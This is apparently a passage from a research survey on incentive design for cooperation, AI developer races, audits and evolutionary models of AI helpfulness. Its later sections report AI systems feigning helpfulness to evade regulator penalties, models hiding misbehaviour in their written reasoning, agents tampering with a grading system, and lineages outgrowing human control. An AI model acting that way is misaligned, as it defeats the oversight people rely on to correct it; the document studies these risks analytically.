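Suppose, for example, that the number of contributions needed in the six-player game is equally likely to be anything from one to six. Each contribution then has a one-in-six chance of being decisive, whatever the others do. At a 90 per cent risk of disaster, contributing is worth 15 per cent of a player's wealth. If it costs 20 per cent, no player gains by contributing, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a known threshold of three, contributing at that cost would still be worthwhile if between 21 and 61 per cent of the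 population contributed. If contributing costs 10 per cent, however, it is worthwhile under the same uncertainty whatever share of the population contributes. Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore harmful when contributing is expensive, and a designer can counter it by reducing that cost as well as by funding research.

### First rewards, then penalties

A designer with a limited budget can reward contributors or penalise free riders. Even if each unit of spending changes a player's payoff by one unit either way, the same budget has a larger effect on each person when fewer people share it. Rewards therefore change individual payoffs more when contributors are rare, and penalties do so when free riders are rare.

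In the six-player game, suppose each group has a budget of 1.7 per cent of wealth per player. The group divides this equally among its contributors as rewards or among its free riders as penalties.

| Incentive | Contributions spread from | They settle at | Groups that suffer a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 72% | 4.8% |
| Rewards | any share above zero | 75% | 3.3% |
| Penalties | 11% | 82% | 1.0% |
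| Rewards up to 50%, then penalties | any share above zero | 82% | 1.0% |

Rewards remove the threshold but do little to raise the final level. Penalties barely move the threshold but greatly reduce the number of disasters once contributions are common. Starting from almost no contributors with penalties alone would take a budget of about 10 per cent of wealth per player, roughly six times as much.

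In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) find the same pattern in simulations of 50 players in groups of ten. If rewards and penalties are equally efficient, the best time to switch from one to the other is when half of the population contributes, whatever the risk or the number of contributors needed. If the designer cannot measure the share of contributors precisely and the risk is low, switching late does much less harm than switching early. Combining rewards and penalties matters most when the risk is low but a group needs many contributors.

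Switching from rewards to penalties can also reduce the budget needed. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) studies an ordinary public goods game, where every contribution helps the group and there is no threshold. In its main example, players meet in groups of five, and a player who contributes 1 gets 0.4 of it back, a net loss of 0.6. Rewards alone or penalties alone need a budget of 0.6 per player to bring a population from almost no contributors to full cooperation. Switching at the halfway point needs only about 0.31.

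Switching from rewards to penalties also establishes cooperation at a lower total cost than using either alone. Chen and colleagues calculated the cost of restoring full cooperation after one free rider appears. Rewards cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as penalties in this case, because the institution has to pay everyone who is already cooperating. Switching costs about as much as penalties alone.

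These comparisons assume that a penalty costs the institution as much as a reward of the same size. In practice, fines bring in money, although inspections and court cases are expensive. If fines cover the cost of enforcement, the designer can use large penalties from the start, and the argument for beginning with rewards is weaker. That argument is stronger where nobody has the power to fine, which Góis and colleagues consider the usual situation in climate agreements. Penalties also require the institution to identify free riders, and evolving AI systems might become good at avoiding detection.

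*Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* (2025), a review, cites two meta-analyses in which both rewards and penalties increased cooperation among people, but finds conflicting results on which works better. Chen and colleagues note that players in experiments also often switch from rewards to penalties, but typically when contributions are falling. In their model, it is best to switch after contributions have risen. People may also react more strongly to penalties than the model assumes, in which case the best switching point would be below one half.

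The players might also choose the incentive themselves. In *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (2025), groups in the collective-risk dilemma vote on whether to set up a rewarding or punishing institution. They cooperate more than groups under earlier designs, especially when the risk is low.

### The cheapest incentive in a finite population

In a finite population, free riding can return by mistake after it has disappeared, and the institution then has to pay again. The computer scientist The Anh Han and co-authors have calculated the minimum an institution must spend to keep cooperation at a chosen level.

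Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, consider *N* players who can each pay *c* to give another player *b*. Players copy one another according to the difference in payoffs, and *β* measures how strongly they respond to it. Mistakes are so rare that everyone is usually doing the same thing. For the population to spend at least a fraction *ω* of its time cooperating, each cooperator must receive an incentive of at least

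*θ*₀ = *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1) + ln(*ω*/(1 − *ω*))/((*N* − 1)*β*).

The first two terms cancel the disadvantage of cooperating, and the third makes up for people's weak response to payoffs. With 50 players, a cost of 1, a benefit of 2 and a target of 90 per cent, the incentive is 1.09 if *β* is 1 and 5.5 if *β* is 0.01. A penalty of the same size on each free rider has the same effect on behaviour.

When players respond strongly enough to payoffs, an incentive larger than the smallest sufficient one can shorten the transition so much that the institution spends less in total, as with the large subsidy for imitators described earlier. Duong and Han prove that there is a critical value of *β* below which the institution should pay exactly *θ*₀. Above it, at least in populations that are not too large, the institution only has to compare *θ*₀ with one larger value.

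Their formulas also show that rewards cost about 22 per cent more than penalties if 50 players respond very strongly and the incentive is large enough to make cooperating more profitable than free riding. When a lone free rider appears, the institution has to either reward 49 people or punish one. The 22 per cent figure understates the cost of rewards, because it counts spending only while both kinds of player are present. An institution that kept rewarding everybody after the last free rider had gone would pay much more.

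In *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2023), the institution rewards all cooperators or punishes all free riders at each moment, whichever is cheaper. Both have the same effect on behaviour, so this never costs more than using one kind of incentive throughout. With 50 players, it costs about a quarter as much as rewards alone and about a third as much as penalties alone.

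Duong and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not cover the collective-risk dilemma. The results assume that cooperating has the same net cost however many others cooperate, whereas in the six-player game cooperating is worthwhile without a reward once 13 per cent contribute, so an institution could then stop paying. *Cost Optimisation of Individual-Based Institutional Reward Incentives for Promoting Cooperation* (2024) studies incentives that stop once the number of cooperators reaches a set level, but only in games without a threshold for disaster.

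### Races between AI developers

AI developers may face a similar dilemma if each can get ahead by skipping safety work and the resulting accident could harm everyone. Researchers have built several evolutionary models of this situation, but they chose the payoffs to represent plausible incentives and did not estimate them from the behaviour of real companies.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers racing to be first to dominate an application of AI. Each developer either always takes safety precautions, never takes them, or takes them at first and then copies its rival's last move. Skipping precautions is faster and cheaper, but it may lead to a disaster, and others may find out and penalise the developer.

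The central result for short races needs only the first two strategies. Let the prize be worth 1, let an unsafe developer work *s* times as fast as a safe one, and let *p* be the probability that an unsafe winner loses the prize in a disaster. Ignoring smaller costs and income, a developer's payoff per unit of time is:

| Developer | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
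| Unsafe | *s*(1 − *p*) | *s*(1 − *p*)/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But safety is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

When the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent, a population of developers that imitate one another and occasionally make mistakes will mostly choose safety without regulation. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they mostly choose speed, although they would all earn more if everyone chose safety. Regulation helps in this range; at a risk of 50 per cent, for example, a fine of just over 0.375 per unit of time makes safety the better choice whatever the rival does. Below 33 per cent, two unsafe developers earn more than two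 safe ones even after allowing for disasters, so forcing them to be safe slows down innovation that is beneficial in the model.

That last conclusion depends heavily on who bears the harm. In the table, a disaster harms only the developer. If outsiders also suffer a loss nine times the value of the prize, racing is worthwhile for society only when the risk is below about 3 per cent, though the developers' incentives have not changed. Han and colleagues also examined disasters that harm all the competitors, and still found that regulation helps only under some conditions. But someone who fears an existential catastrophe would put the loss to outsiders far above nine times the prize, in which case racing would be worthwhile for society only at very low risk.

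When the race is long and the prize is far off, developers' current income and costs have more influence on their choices. Han and colleagues find that under some conditions developers may then be too cautious, and society would gain from encouraging them to take more risks. A regulator would therefore need to know how near the prize is as well as how dangerous the technology is.

### Voluntary commitments

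A regulator that doesn't know the risk could let developers choose whether to make a binding safety commitment. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, compare penalising all unsafe development with penalising only developers who break a promise to be safe. They find that penalising all unsafe development can suppress beneficial risk-taking, while enforceable voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes in all the short races they consider.

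Suppose again that unsafe development in the table above is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If the risk is 50 per cent, two safe developers earn 0.5 each and two unsafe ones earn 0.375 each, so both gain from a mutual promise to develop safely. Either would earn 0.75 by breaking the promise while the other kept it, so the penalty must exceed 0.25 to deter this. If the risk is only 20 per cent, two unsafe developers earn 0.6 each, and neither has a reason to make the promise. The arrangement therefore restrains developers when they would all gain from restraint, and the regulator does not need to know the risk.

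But the developers have to know it, and they consider only their own losses. Two companies that both benefit from racing will not sign a commitment just because an accident would harm everyone else. Voluntary commitments can solve the developers' dilemma, but they do not replace liability or regulation when most of the harm falls on others.

### Paying auditors

Enforcement requires finding out which systems are unsafe. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) ask how a government should pay independent auditors when it cannot tell a rigorous audit from a superficial one. In their model, auditors choose whether to invest in rigorous methods, and AI companies choose whether to be safe, unsafe, or safe only when they face a rigorous auditor.

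Rewarding auditors mainly for catching unsafe companies can destroy the market for good audits. Suppose a rigorous audit costs 1 more than a superficial one, catching an unsafe company earns 5, and companies adapt to the quality of their auditor. A rigorous auditor meets only safe companies, so it catches nobody and loses 1. A superficial auditor also catches nobody but avoids the extra cost. Auditors therefore stop investing in rigorous methods, and the companies become unsafe.

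Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. With a payment of 5, a rigorous auditor earns 4 after costs. A superficial auditor keeps less than 4 on average if the government discovers more than a fifth of the failures that auditor misses. The scheme therefore needs an independent way to find missed failures, such as incident reports. Relying on this is a weakness if the first failure an auditor misses could be catastrophic.

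### Users who trust or check

Users can put pressure on developers as well, by refusing to adopt unsafe systems. In Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, users interact repeatedly with developers who produce either safe or unsafe AI. Checking a system costs the user something, and the model treats trust as checking less often. Users have five strategies:

- always adopt the system without checking;
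- never adopt it;
- adopt and check, and stop using the system after unsafe behaviour;
- do the same, but check only occasionally after a run of safe behaviour;
- do the same as the third strategy, but check only occasionally after a run of unsafe behaviour.

The model has three long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. Safe systems become widely used when the penalty for unsafe behaviour is greater than the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least sometimes.

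The payoffs show why both conditions matter. If all users check, an unsafe developer can lose nearly all its sales, so safety may be more profitable even without a penalty. But once all the systems are safe, users who never check save money, so others imitate them. Unsafe developers can then return unless the penalty deters them. A penalty alone does not help if nobody adopts AI, because a safe developer then pays for safety and sells nothing.

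It is easier to start using AI when checking it takes little effort. Suppose a safe system is worth 4 to a user in each of ten rounds and an unsafe one −4. A user who adopts blindly gains on average only if more than half of the systems are safe. If checking takes 0.5 off the payoff in all ten rounds, a user who checks, and stops using the system after one bad experience, gains on average if more than about 20 per cent are safe. If checking takes off 2 per round, the threshold rises to about 55 per cent, so checking no longer makes it easier to start.

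Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, let the regulator adapt too. AI companies produce true or false information, users adopt it or ignore it, and regulators decide whether to act. Let *y* be the share of users who adopt and *z* the share of regulators who act. True information spreads among companies when

*y*(*R* + *L*) + *zF*(1 + *α*) > *C*,

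where *R* is the revenue from true information that users adopt, *L* is the loss of reputation from false information, *F* is the regulator's reward for true information, *αF* is its fine for false information, and *C* is the cost of producing true information.

Li and colleagues conclude that neither regulation nor the market is enough alone, but this depends on the size of the incentives. It holds when *R* + *L* is 4, *F*(1 + *α*) is 3 and *C* is 5, because only the two together exceed the cost. If *R* + *L* were 6, the market would be enough once most users had adopted, and a large enough fine could be enough even if no users had. The model also can't be used to tell whether rewards or fines are cheaper, because the regulator's payoff includes neither the rewards it pays nor the fines it collects.

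### When users choose between two kinds of AI

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) examines competition between two AI systems. One does whatever wins the user's approval, even if it harms others. The other checks each request for harm and may modify or refuse it, which makes that system less useful to the person asking. Users share their experiences, and the community keeps a record of accumulated harm.

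Under certain assumptions about how readily people pay attention to others' experiences, the audited system almost always takes over once adoption passes a critical level. Below that level, users drift back to the approval-seeking system. The community must also be small enough to switch before it uses up a limited stock of resources. Size here means the number of independent sources of experience, so a large community in which everyone repeats the same stories counts as small.

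The audited system reduces harm only if its audit measures what the community values, and it may still allow harms that appear after everybody has adopted it. In the model, a community cannot leave the audited system once it is dominant. A temporary reward that pushes the system past the critical level could therefore lock in a faulty audit as easily as a good one, so a designer should test the audit before offering the reward.

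## When selection keeps AI systems useful to people

Most of the incentives described so far act on people and companies, but AI systems may also form an evolving population, in which the versions that people fund, copy and repair become more common. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) turn this suggestion into a model with conditions that a designer could influence.

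Dependence on people is not enough to keep AI systems useful to them. If one lineage (the copies and successive versions of one model) improves public health, and a healthier population can support more AI, every lineage gains, including those that did nothing. But only the helpful lineage has used its resources on the work, so it loses ground to the others. Helpfulness can spread only if people give helpful systems something that they withhold from the rest.

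### Helpfulness as insurance

Copies of one model share weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single failure can stop all of them at once. Somebody then has to decide which copies to restore. Helping people slows a lineage's growth somewhat in normal times, but if people mostly restore copies that have been helping them, it also makes the lineage more likely to be restored after a shared failure.

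Whether the insurance is worthwhile depends on how growth compounds. A lineage's size after many generations is its starting size multiplied by each generation's growth factor, so one very bad generation can cancel many good ones. In the long run, selection favours the lineage whose growth factor has the highest average logarithm.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a shock. In a normal generation, a helpful copy leaves 1 successor, while a self-directed copy, which spends everything on its own replication, leaves 1.2. In a shock, helpful copies leave 0.8 successors and self-directed ones 0.1, because people restore mainly the helpful ones. If a fraction *f* of a lineage's copies are helpful, its long-run growth rate is

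0.9 ln(1.2 − 0.2*f*) + 0.1 ln(0.1 + 0.7*f*),

which is highest when *f* is about 0.47.

| Lineage | Growth factor, normal | Growth factor, shock | Size after nine normal generations and one shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| All helpful | 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| All self-directed | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 47% helpful | 1.11 | 0.43 | 1.06 |

A self-directed copy leaves more successors on average than a helpful one (1.09 versus 0.98), but the self-directed lineage shrinks fastest, and only the mixed lineage grows. This can happen without any copy caring about people or foreseeing a shock.

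The favoured share of helpful copies falls to zero if people restore self-directed copies at 0.32 or more instead of 0.1. At 0.4, a wholly self-directed lineage grows by 7.5 per cent per generation. People can therefore restore helpful copies at more than twice the rate of self-directed ones after a shock and still provide no lasting incentive to help.

The long-run result may also take a while to appear. With the original numbers, one shock cancels about 18 normal generations of the self-directed lineage's gains over the mixed one. There is a 15 per cent chance that 18 generations pass without a shock, and if the two lineages started with equal numbers, self-directed copies would by then outnumber the mixed lineage by more than four to one. That matters if a self-directed majority could do irreversible harm in the meantime.

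### How accurate people must be, and how necessary

Lo and Zhao express the favoured share in terms of a few quantities. Let *p* be the probability of a shock and *c* the fraction of normal growth that a helpful copy gives up. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they target their help. Each copy that people restore leaves *h* successors after a shock, and every copy leaves a further *a* through the lineage's own backups. Without other rewards, the favoured share is

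*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*/*h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that a copy has without helping anyone, either because people restore some self-directed copies or because the lineage can recover by itself.

The numbers in the example fit a case where the cost is one sixth, there are no backups, people restore eight in nine helpful copies and one in nine self-directed ones, and each restored copy has 0.9 successors. The insurance is then worth 0.60, and subtracting 0.13 leaves 0.47.

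For selection to favour any helpfulness, targeting must be accurate enough:

*s* > [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *a*/*h*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*].

The same condition, solved for *a*/*h*, limits how well AI can recover without people:

*a*/*h* < (2*s* − 1)*p*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*).

In the example, people must target with more than 71 per cent accuracy. Their accuracy is 89 per cent, so helpfulness disappears once the lineage's own recovery reaches 41 per cent of what people provide. Even perfect targeting would raise this limit only to 67 per cent. The limits are much tighter if shocks are rare. With a 2 per cent chance of a shock and a cost of 10 per cent, which Lo and Zhao use in several illustrations, people need about 86 per cent accuracy even if AI has no backups. Even perfect accuracy is not enough once AI's own recovery reaches about a fifth of what people provide.

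Unfortunately, making AI systems more reliable weakens their incentive to be helpful. In the example, halving the frequency of shocks lowers the favoured share from 47 to 16 per cent. Lo and Zhao count a coordinated shutdown as a shock, so a designer could in principle replace accidental failures with scheduled shutdowns, after which each system would need people's approval to restart.

Rewards in normal times are a simpler remedy. If people also give the copies they favour extra resources worth a fraction *B* of normal growth, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. In the example, a reward worth about 0.26 successors would be enough. Helpful copies then do at least as well as self-directed ones in normal times and better after a shock. This reward has to continue, like the bonus that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

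### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can spend resources on backups instead of on helping people. In the example, each 1 per cent of normal growth spent on helping adds 0.042 successors after a shock. If the same spending on backups adds more than that, selection eliminates helpfulness. Lo and Zhao find that the switch is abrupt, so the current helpfulness of AI systems might give people little warning. Better backups that use none of a lineage's resources would instead reduce helpfulness gradually.

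Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people have a fixed stock of spare hardware and electricity for restoring systems, each copy receives less as copies multiply, and the lineage's own backups become more important. Helpfulness eventually disappears for good if the AI population can grow without human help. Otherwise, shocks keep the population from growing indefinitely, and in Lo and Zhao's simulation helpfulness returns each time the numbers fall. This argument applies to hardware but much less to software patches, because one patch can repair any number of copies.

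People may also stop distinguishing between helpful and self-directed systems. Checking takes effort, while the benefits of helpful AI may reach everybody, so supporting only helpful systems is a public good. Lo and Zhao model this with two inherited human types, one that helps only helpful systems and one that helps any system. If both types benefit equally from helpful AI, the selective type dies out, and helpful AI disappears with it.

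If people who target receive some benefit that others don't, the outcome depends on how many people already target. Suppose everyone who targets is 89 per cent accurate, as in the example, and everyone else restores copies at random. Selection then favours any helpfulness only if more than 55 per cent of people target. If targeting is worthwhile only when at least 30 per cent of AI behaviour is helpful, about 77 per cent must target before the habit can spread. This is a coordination game with a high threshold, so a designer might need to subsidise checking only until enough people take part. But if all the benefits are shared, the subsidy has to be permanent.

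Even the self-sustaining case relies on the favourable assumption that people who target gain more as AI becomes more helpful. In the model of Bashir and colleagues, users have less reason to check once all systems are safe. If the same is true of targeting, people will do less of it once it has made AI helpful.

### When some helpfulness is too little

The share of helpful behaviour that maximises AI growth need not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao let each unit of helpful AI activity raise human population growth by *β*₊ and each unit of self-directed activity lower it by *β*₋. The influence of both rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If that influence has no upper limit, human survival requires a helpful share of at least

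*β*₋/(*β*₊ + *β*₋).

The threshold is one half when a helpful copy does as much good as a self-directed copy does harm, so the 47 per cent in the example is just below it.

In this model, AI can drive the human population to zero only if it can recover from shocks without people. If it needs people to recover, a shrinking human population restores fewer AI systems, so shocks reduce their number and their harmful influence declines. In one simulation, people recover after such a collapse, and then AI starts to grow again.

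Suppose instead that every copy's backups yield 0.25 successors after a shock, and people add another 0.7 only for helpful copies. Selection favours a helpful share of 28 per cent. But AI could then grow by about 2.6 per cent per generation without human help, or 3.6-fold over a human generation containing 50 AI generations. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions and a required share of one half, people decline towards extinction while AI keeps growing.

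Chance can decide the outcome when a larger human population is better able to restore AI. The population and AI's helpfulness may then grow together, or a decline in each may reduce the other. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from the same starting point, and helpfulness reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of them. Five shocks struck during the first human generation in one successful run, compared with one in a failed run. The extra shocks slowed the growth of AI and gave people time to expand their capacity to restore it.

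To see how demanding their conditions are, Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of shock frequency, cost, accuracy and required share from illustrative ranges. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4 per cent of them, even though they assumed that AI had no backups. A reward worth 20 per cent of normal growth raised this to 36 per cent. Nobody has good estimates of the ranges, so these percentages are not probabilities of survival, but they suggest that insurance alone is a fragile basis for coexistence and that a designer should prioritise rewards.

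### Penalties that favour pretence

People currently control most deployment, so they can do more than decide what to restore. Lo and Zhao consider a regulator that reduces the replication of any system it judges to be self-directed. The regulator misjudges the same fraction *ε* of helpful systems and of self-directed ones. Two other types of system avoid the penalty. One remains self-directed but gives up some fitness to look helpful, and the other gives up some fitness to replicate outside the regulator's reach.

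Let *c* again be the cost of real helpfulness, *d* the cost of the cheaper form of evasion and *π* the fraction of successors that a penalised system loses. Helpful systems grow fastest only if

*c*/(1 − 2*ε* + *cε*) < *π* < (*d* − *c*)/[*ε*(1 − *c*)].

A weak penalty leaves self-directed behaviour profitable. A heavy one also hurts helpful systems that the regulator misjudges, while systems that specialise in looking helpful escape it. With *c* = 0.10, *ε* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.15, the penalty must be between about 12 and 56 per cent to avoid both problems. At 90 per cent, helpful systems keep 82 per cent of normal growth, but those that only look helpful keep 85 per cent and therefore spread.

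Reducing errors is more useful here than increasing the penalty. If the error rate falls to 5 per cent, any penalty above about 11 per cent works, including a total ban on systems judged to be self-directed. But if pretence reduces growth by only 11 per cent and the error rate stays at 10 per cent, no penalty works. The model assumes that pretence always succeeds, which is too pessimistic if regulators can improve their tests. Still, an experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited by Lo and Zhao, supports the basic concern. Strong penalties for misbehaviour visible in AI models' written reasoning led the models to conceal it.

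Control also has to last, because once penalties end, selection returns the population to whatever the remaining incentives favour. If people then restore systems indiscriminately and helping lowers a system's fitness by 5 per cent, the ratio of fully helpful to fully self-directed systems falls to about 8 per cent of its former value over 50 AI generations. Average behaviour may change much more slowly if control has made self-directed systems very rare. In three simulated cases, average helpfulness over the first human generation after control was at least 87 per cent, although the long-run levels were 48, 20 and 38 per cent. The median time to approach those levels was between 12 and 45 human generations. A regulator who looked only at current behaviour could conclude, long before the damage appeared, that control was no longer necessary.

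To restrict AI, people must also be able to manage without it. Lo and Zhao suppose that independence puts people at a disadvantage in normal times but protects them when AI fails. As failures become rarer, selection among people favours greater dependence, which weakens the penalties they can impose on AI. More reliable AI can therefore reduce both its incentive to be helpful and people's ability to enforce helpfulness.

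### Systems that design their successors

In Lo and Zhao's model, each lineage passes on a fixed tendency to help. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers programs that design successors quite unlike themselves. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its successors. Because a lineage never returns to an earlier design, its possible futures form a branching tree.

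A program that does well today may design poor successors, so its own fitness does not determine how its lineage will do. Harris therefore uses the lineage exponent, which is the long-run compound growth rate of all a program's descendants. Without further assumptions, average fitness is not guaranteed to rise and can even fall to zero, for example if every program designs one successor slightly worse than itself.

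Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only further locked copies. Once a very fit program appears, its locked copies preserve its fitness and multiply at its full rate. Unlocked programs eventually fall behind because they lose part of each generation to new locked copies.

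This condition preserves any trait that raises fitness, including a harmful one. In one version of the model, fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its success in deceiving human evaluators, and the two evolve independently. Selection then maximises both, however little deception contributes, though a small contribution takes longer to have an effect. If deception multiplied a lineage's growth by 1.01, deceptive programs would need about 1,400 generations to go from one in a million to half of the population. If deception used up resources that a program needed for useful work, the fittest program might instead be an honest one.

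Harris therefore suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a computational task, rather than human judgement. AI systems would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators but, as Harris acknowledges, could still gain by cheating on the test. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents worked on cybersecurity tasks. Investigators found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

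Objective tests are also hard to reconcile with Lo and Zhao's mechanism, which depends on people recognising what has helped them. A computer can check a proof more easily than it can check whether a medical service has improved people's lives. The choice is partly between a narrow measure that is hard to game and a broad one that is closer to what people want.

Harris's model has no shared shocks, so lineages gain nothing by insuring against them, and it has no human population that could change its response. Even when almost every program in the model reaches the highest fitness, expected welfare can be disastrous if a single rare program could do unlimited harm. Lo and Zhao's required share doesn't account for this risk, because 1 per cent of self-directed behaviour counts as a small loss whatever that behaviour is.

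*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) distinguishes exchange mutualism, which would benefit both sides even if AI did not care about people, from care mutualism, which depends on AI caring. It argues that neither is stable when one side becomes much more capable. Insurance through restoration is a form of exchange, so it fails when AI no longer needs what people offer. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) is more optimistic about institutions. In its model, reciprocity strengthens coexistence and governance stabilises it, while unlimited mutual dependence and changes that people cannot reverse endanger it. Lo and Zhao go further and ask whether selection would preserve the behaviour such a balance depends on.

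*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulates a process closer to how companies currently choose models. Models with high benchmark scores are used more and leave more descendants, while fine-tuning and changes in training data create variation. The paper proposes an extension that includes models that optimise only for the test, without any improvement in their values. These models resemble the systems that evade Lo and Zhao's penalties by looking helpful.

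### Learning, coordination and merging

Real AI systems can change their behaviour between generations of selection. Brennan and colleagues study agents that learn how to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In their example, the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A lineage grows fastest if 80 per cent of its copies choose the task. A copy that chooses the task with 80 per cent probability succeeds only 68 per cent of the time, while one that always chooses it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. But a lineage made up only of copies that always chose the task would die out the first time the environment rewarded good conduct.

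A learning agent can find the right mixture by counting what people have rewarded, but later training can undo this. Suppose an agent has seen people reward conduct 900 times and the task 100 times, and chooses each in proportion. After 800 more episodes that reward only the task, it chooses conduct half the time. If it remembers only its last 100 episodes, about 44 such episodes have the same effect. Violations increase well before that point, which is why Brennan and colleagues also consider absolute prohibitions. Because later experience cannot weaken these prohibitions, it also cannot correct mistaken ones.

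Learning also makes errors in evaluation more dangerous. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three methods of adaptation: inherited behaviour, learning that successors inherit, and agents that generate and test several variants of themselves. The third method adapts fastest when learning is effective enough. But if the variants are evaluated against the wrong target, testing more of them brings the population to that target sooner.

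In the 80/20 environment, suppose an agent chooses the task 70 per cent of the time and its evaluator wrongly treats 95 per cent as ideal. Moving from 70 to 95 per cent raises the growth that the lineage forgoes from about 2.5 to 13 per cent per generation, even though the evaluator scores the change as steady progress. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. Fast learning therefore helps people only if their evaluation improves quickly too.

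The insurance argument depends on copies of a lineage choosing independently, so that some are helpful when a shock arrives. If a software update makes all copies act alike, the lineage can no longer mix helpful and self-directed copies, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the original example it favours complete helpfulness, because a helpful lineage shrinks more slowly than a self-directed one. If self-directed copies left 0.2 successors after a shock instead of 0.1, independent copies would still be 30 per cent helpful, but coordinated copies would all be self-directed.

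Lo and Zhao also assume asexual reproduction, in which each copy inherits its behaviour from one parent, and Harris's tree rules out merging lineages. But developers can merge models and reuse code from several sources. A trick for passing evaluations could then spread from a self-directed lineage into helpful ones and survive after its original lineage had disappeared. Merging could also do good by giving helpful systems the efficiency of their rivals, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being helpful. Neither model shows which effect would be larger.

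### What the human side leaves out

Lo and Zhao assume that AI directly affects human population growth, without deriving the effect from jobs, food, health or conflict. The threshold for human survival depends on this assumption, so its value is little more than a guess until somebody can estimate AI's benefits and harms to people. The assumption does not affect the thresholds for targeting and autonomy, which concern only the growth of AI lineages.

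Meeting the required share is also not enough for a good outcome, because population size is an incomplete measure of what people could lose. A large human population with no control over its future would count as successful coexistence in the model, although it could fit the definition of an existential catastrophe.

The model is also too pessimistic about how quickly people can respond. In it, people change mainly through inheritance, over generations of 25 to 30 years, while AI may go through 25 to 120 generations in the same time. Real people can notice a danger, fund inspectors and change a law within a few years. This gives a designer more room to act than the model allows, if people still control the resources AI needs.

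## Testing a mechanism on people and AI agents

Most of the results so far come from models and depend on assumptions about how agents respond. Before relying on a mechanism, a designer can test it on simulated players, on groups of people, and on AI agents if they will be part of the population. Simulation makes it practical to compare thousands of designs, but it cannot reveal a response that the simulated players are unable to make. Experiments with people or AI agents can reveal such responses, though they usually involve few players for a short time.

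### Simulated players

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to use neural networks to design mechanisms. The network sets the rules, players respond, and training adjusts the network to improve the outcome.

In one study, a network could give up some of its own payoff to reward or penalise players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It learned to reward cooperation at first, then to punish defection as cooperation spread and rewards used up more of its payoff. Chen and colleagues derived the same sequence mathematically for public goods games, which is some evidence that the sequence does not depend on the details of one model.

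Simulated players can also find ways around a rule. A network called the AI Economist set income taxes for players who gathered materials and built houses, and the players learned to move income between tax years. In simulations of repeated auctions, bidders that could learn colluded more often when the winner paid their own bid than when the winner paid the second-highest bid.

The AI Economist also shows the limits of simulation. It was designed to achieve high total income and high equality, and it set tax rates above 50 per cent at every income level, with the highest, up to 80 per cent, on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept these rates. The best rates also depend on how much less people work when taxes rise, and other researchers have arrived at rates from about 20 to 80 per cent by making different assumptions about this.

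### A policy that won players' votes

The review's main human experiment, published in 2022, let a network learn how to divide a common fund. In each round, one "head" player received 10 coins and three others received between 2 and 10 each. All four chose how many coins to keep and how many to contribute. The fund then grew by a fixed factor, and a policy divided it among the players.

Suppose that the fund doubles and the three poorer players receive 4 coins each. Three simple policies give these results:

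| How the policy divides the fund | Head player's coins if everyone contributes everything | Each other player's coins | Head player's coins if they alone contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| By coins contributed | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| By fraction of own coins contributed | 11 | 11 | 10 |

Equal division rewards free riding, and in experiments contributions to such funds soon collapse. Dividing the fund in proportion to coins contributed makes contributing worthwhile but preserves the inequality. The third policy gives the poorer players more and still leaves the head player slightly better off contributing. That incentive disappears if the others receive only 2 coins each, because full contribution then leaves everyone with 8 and a selfish head player would rather keep 10.

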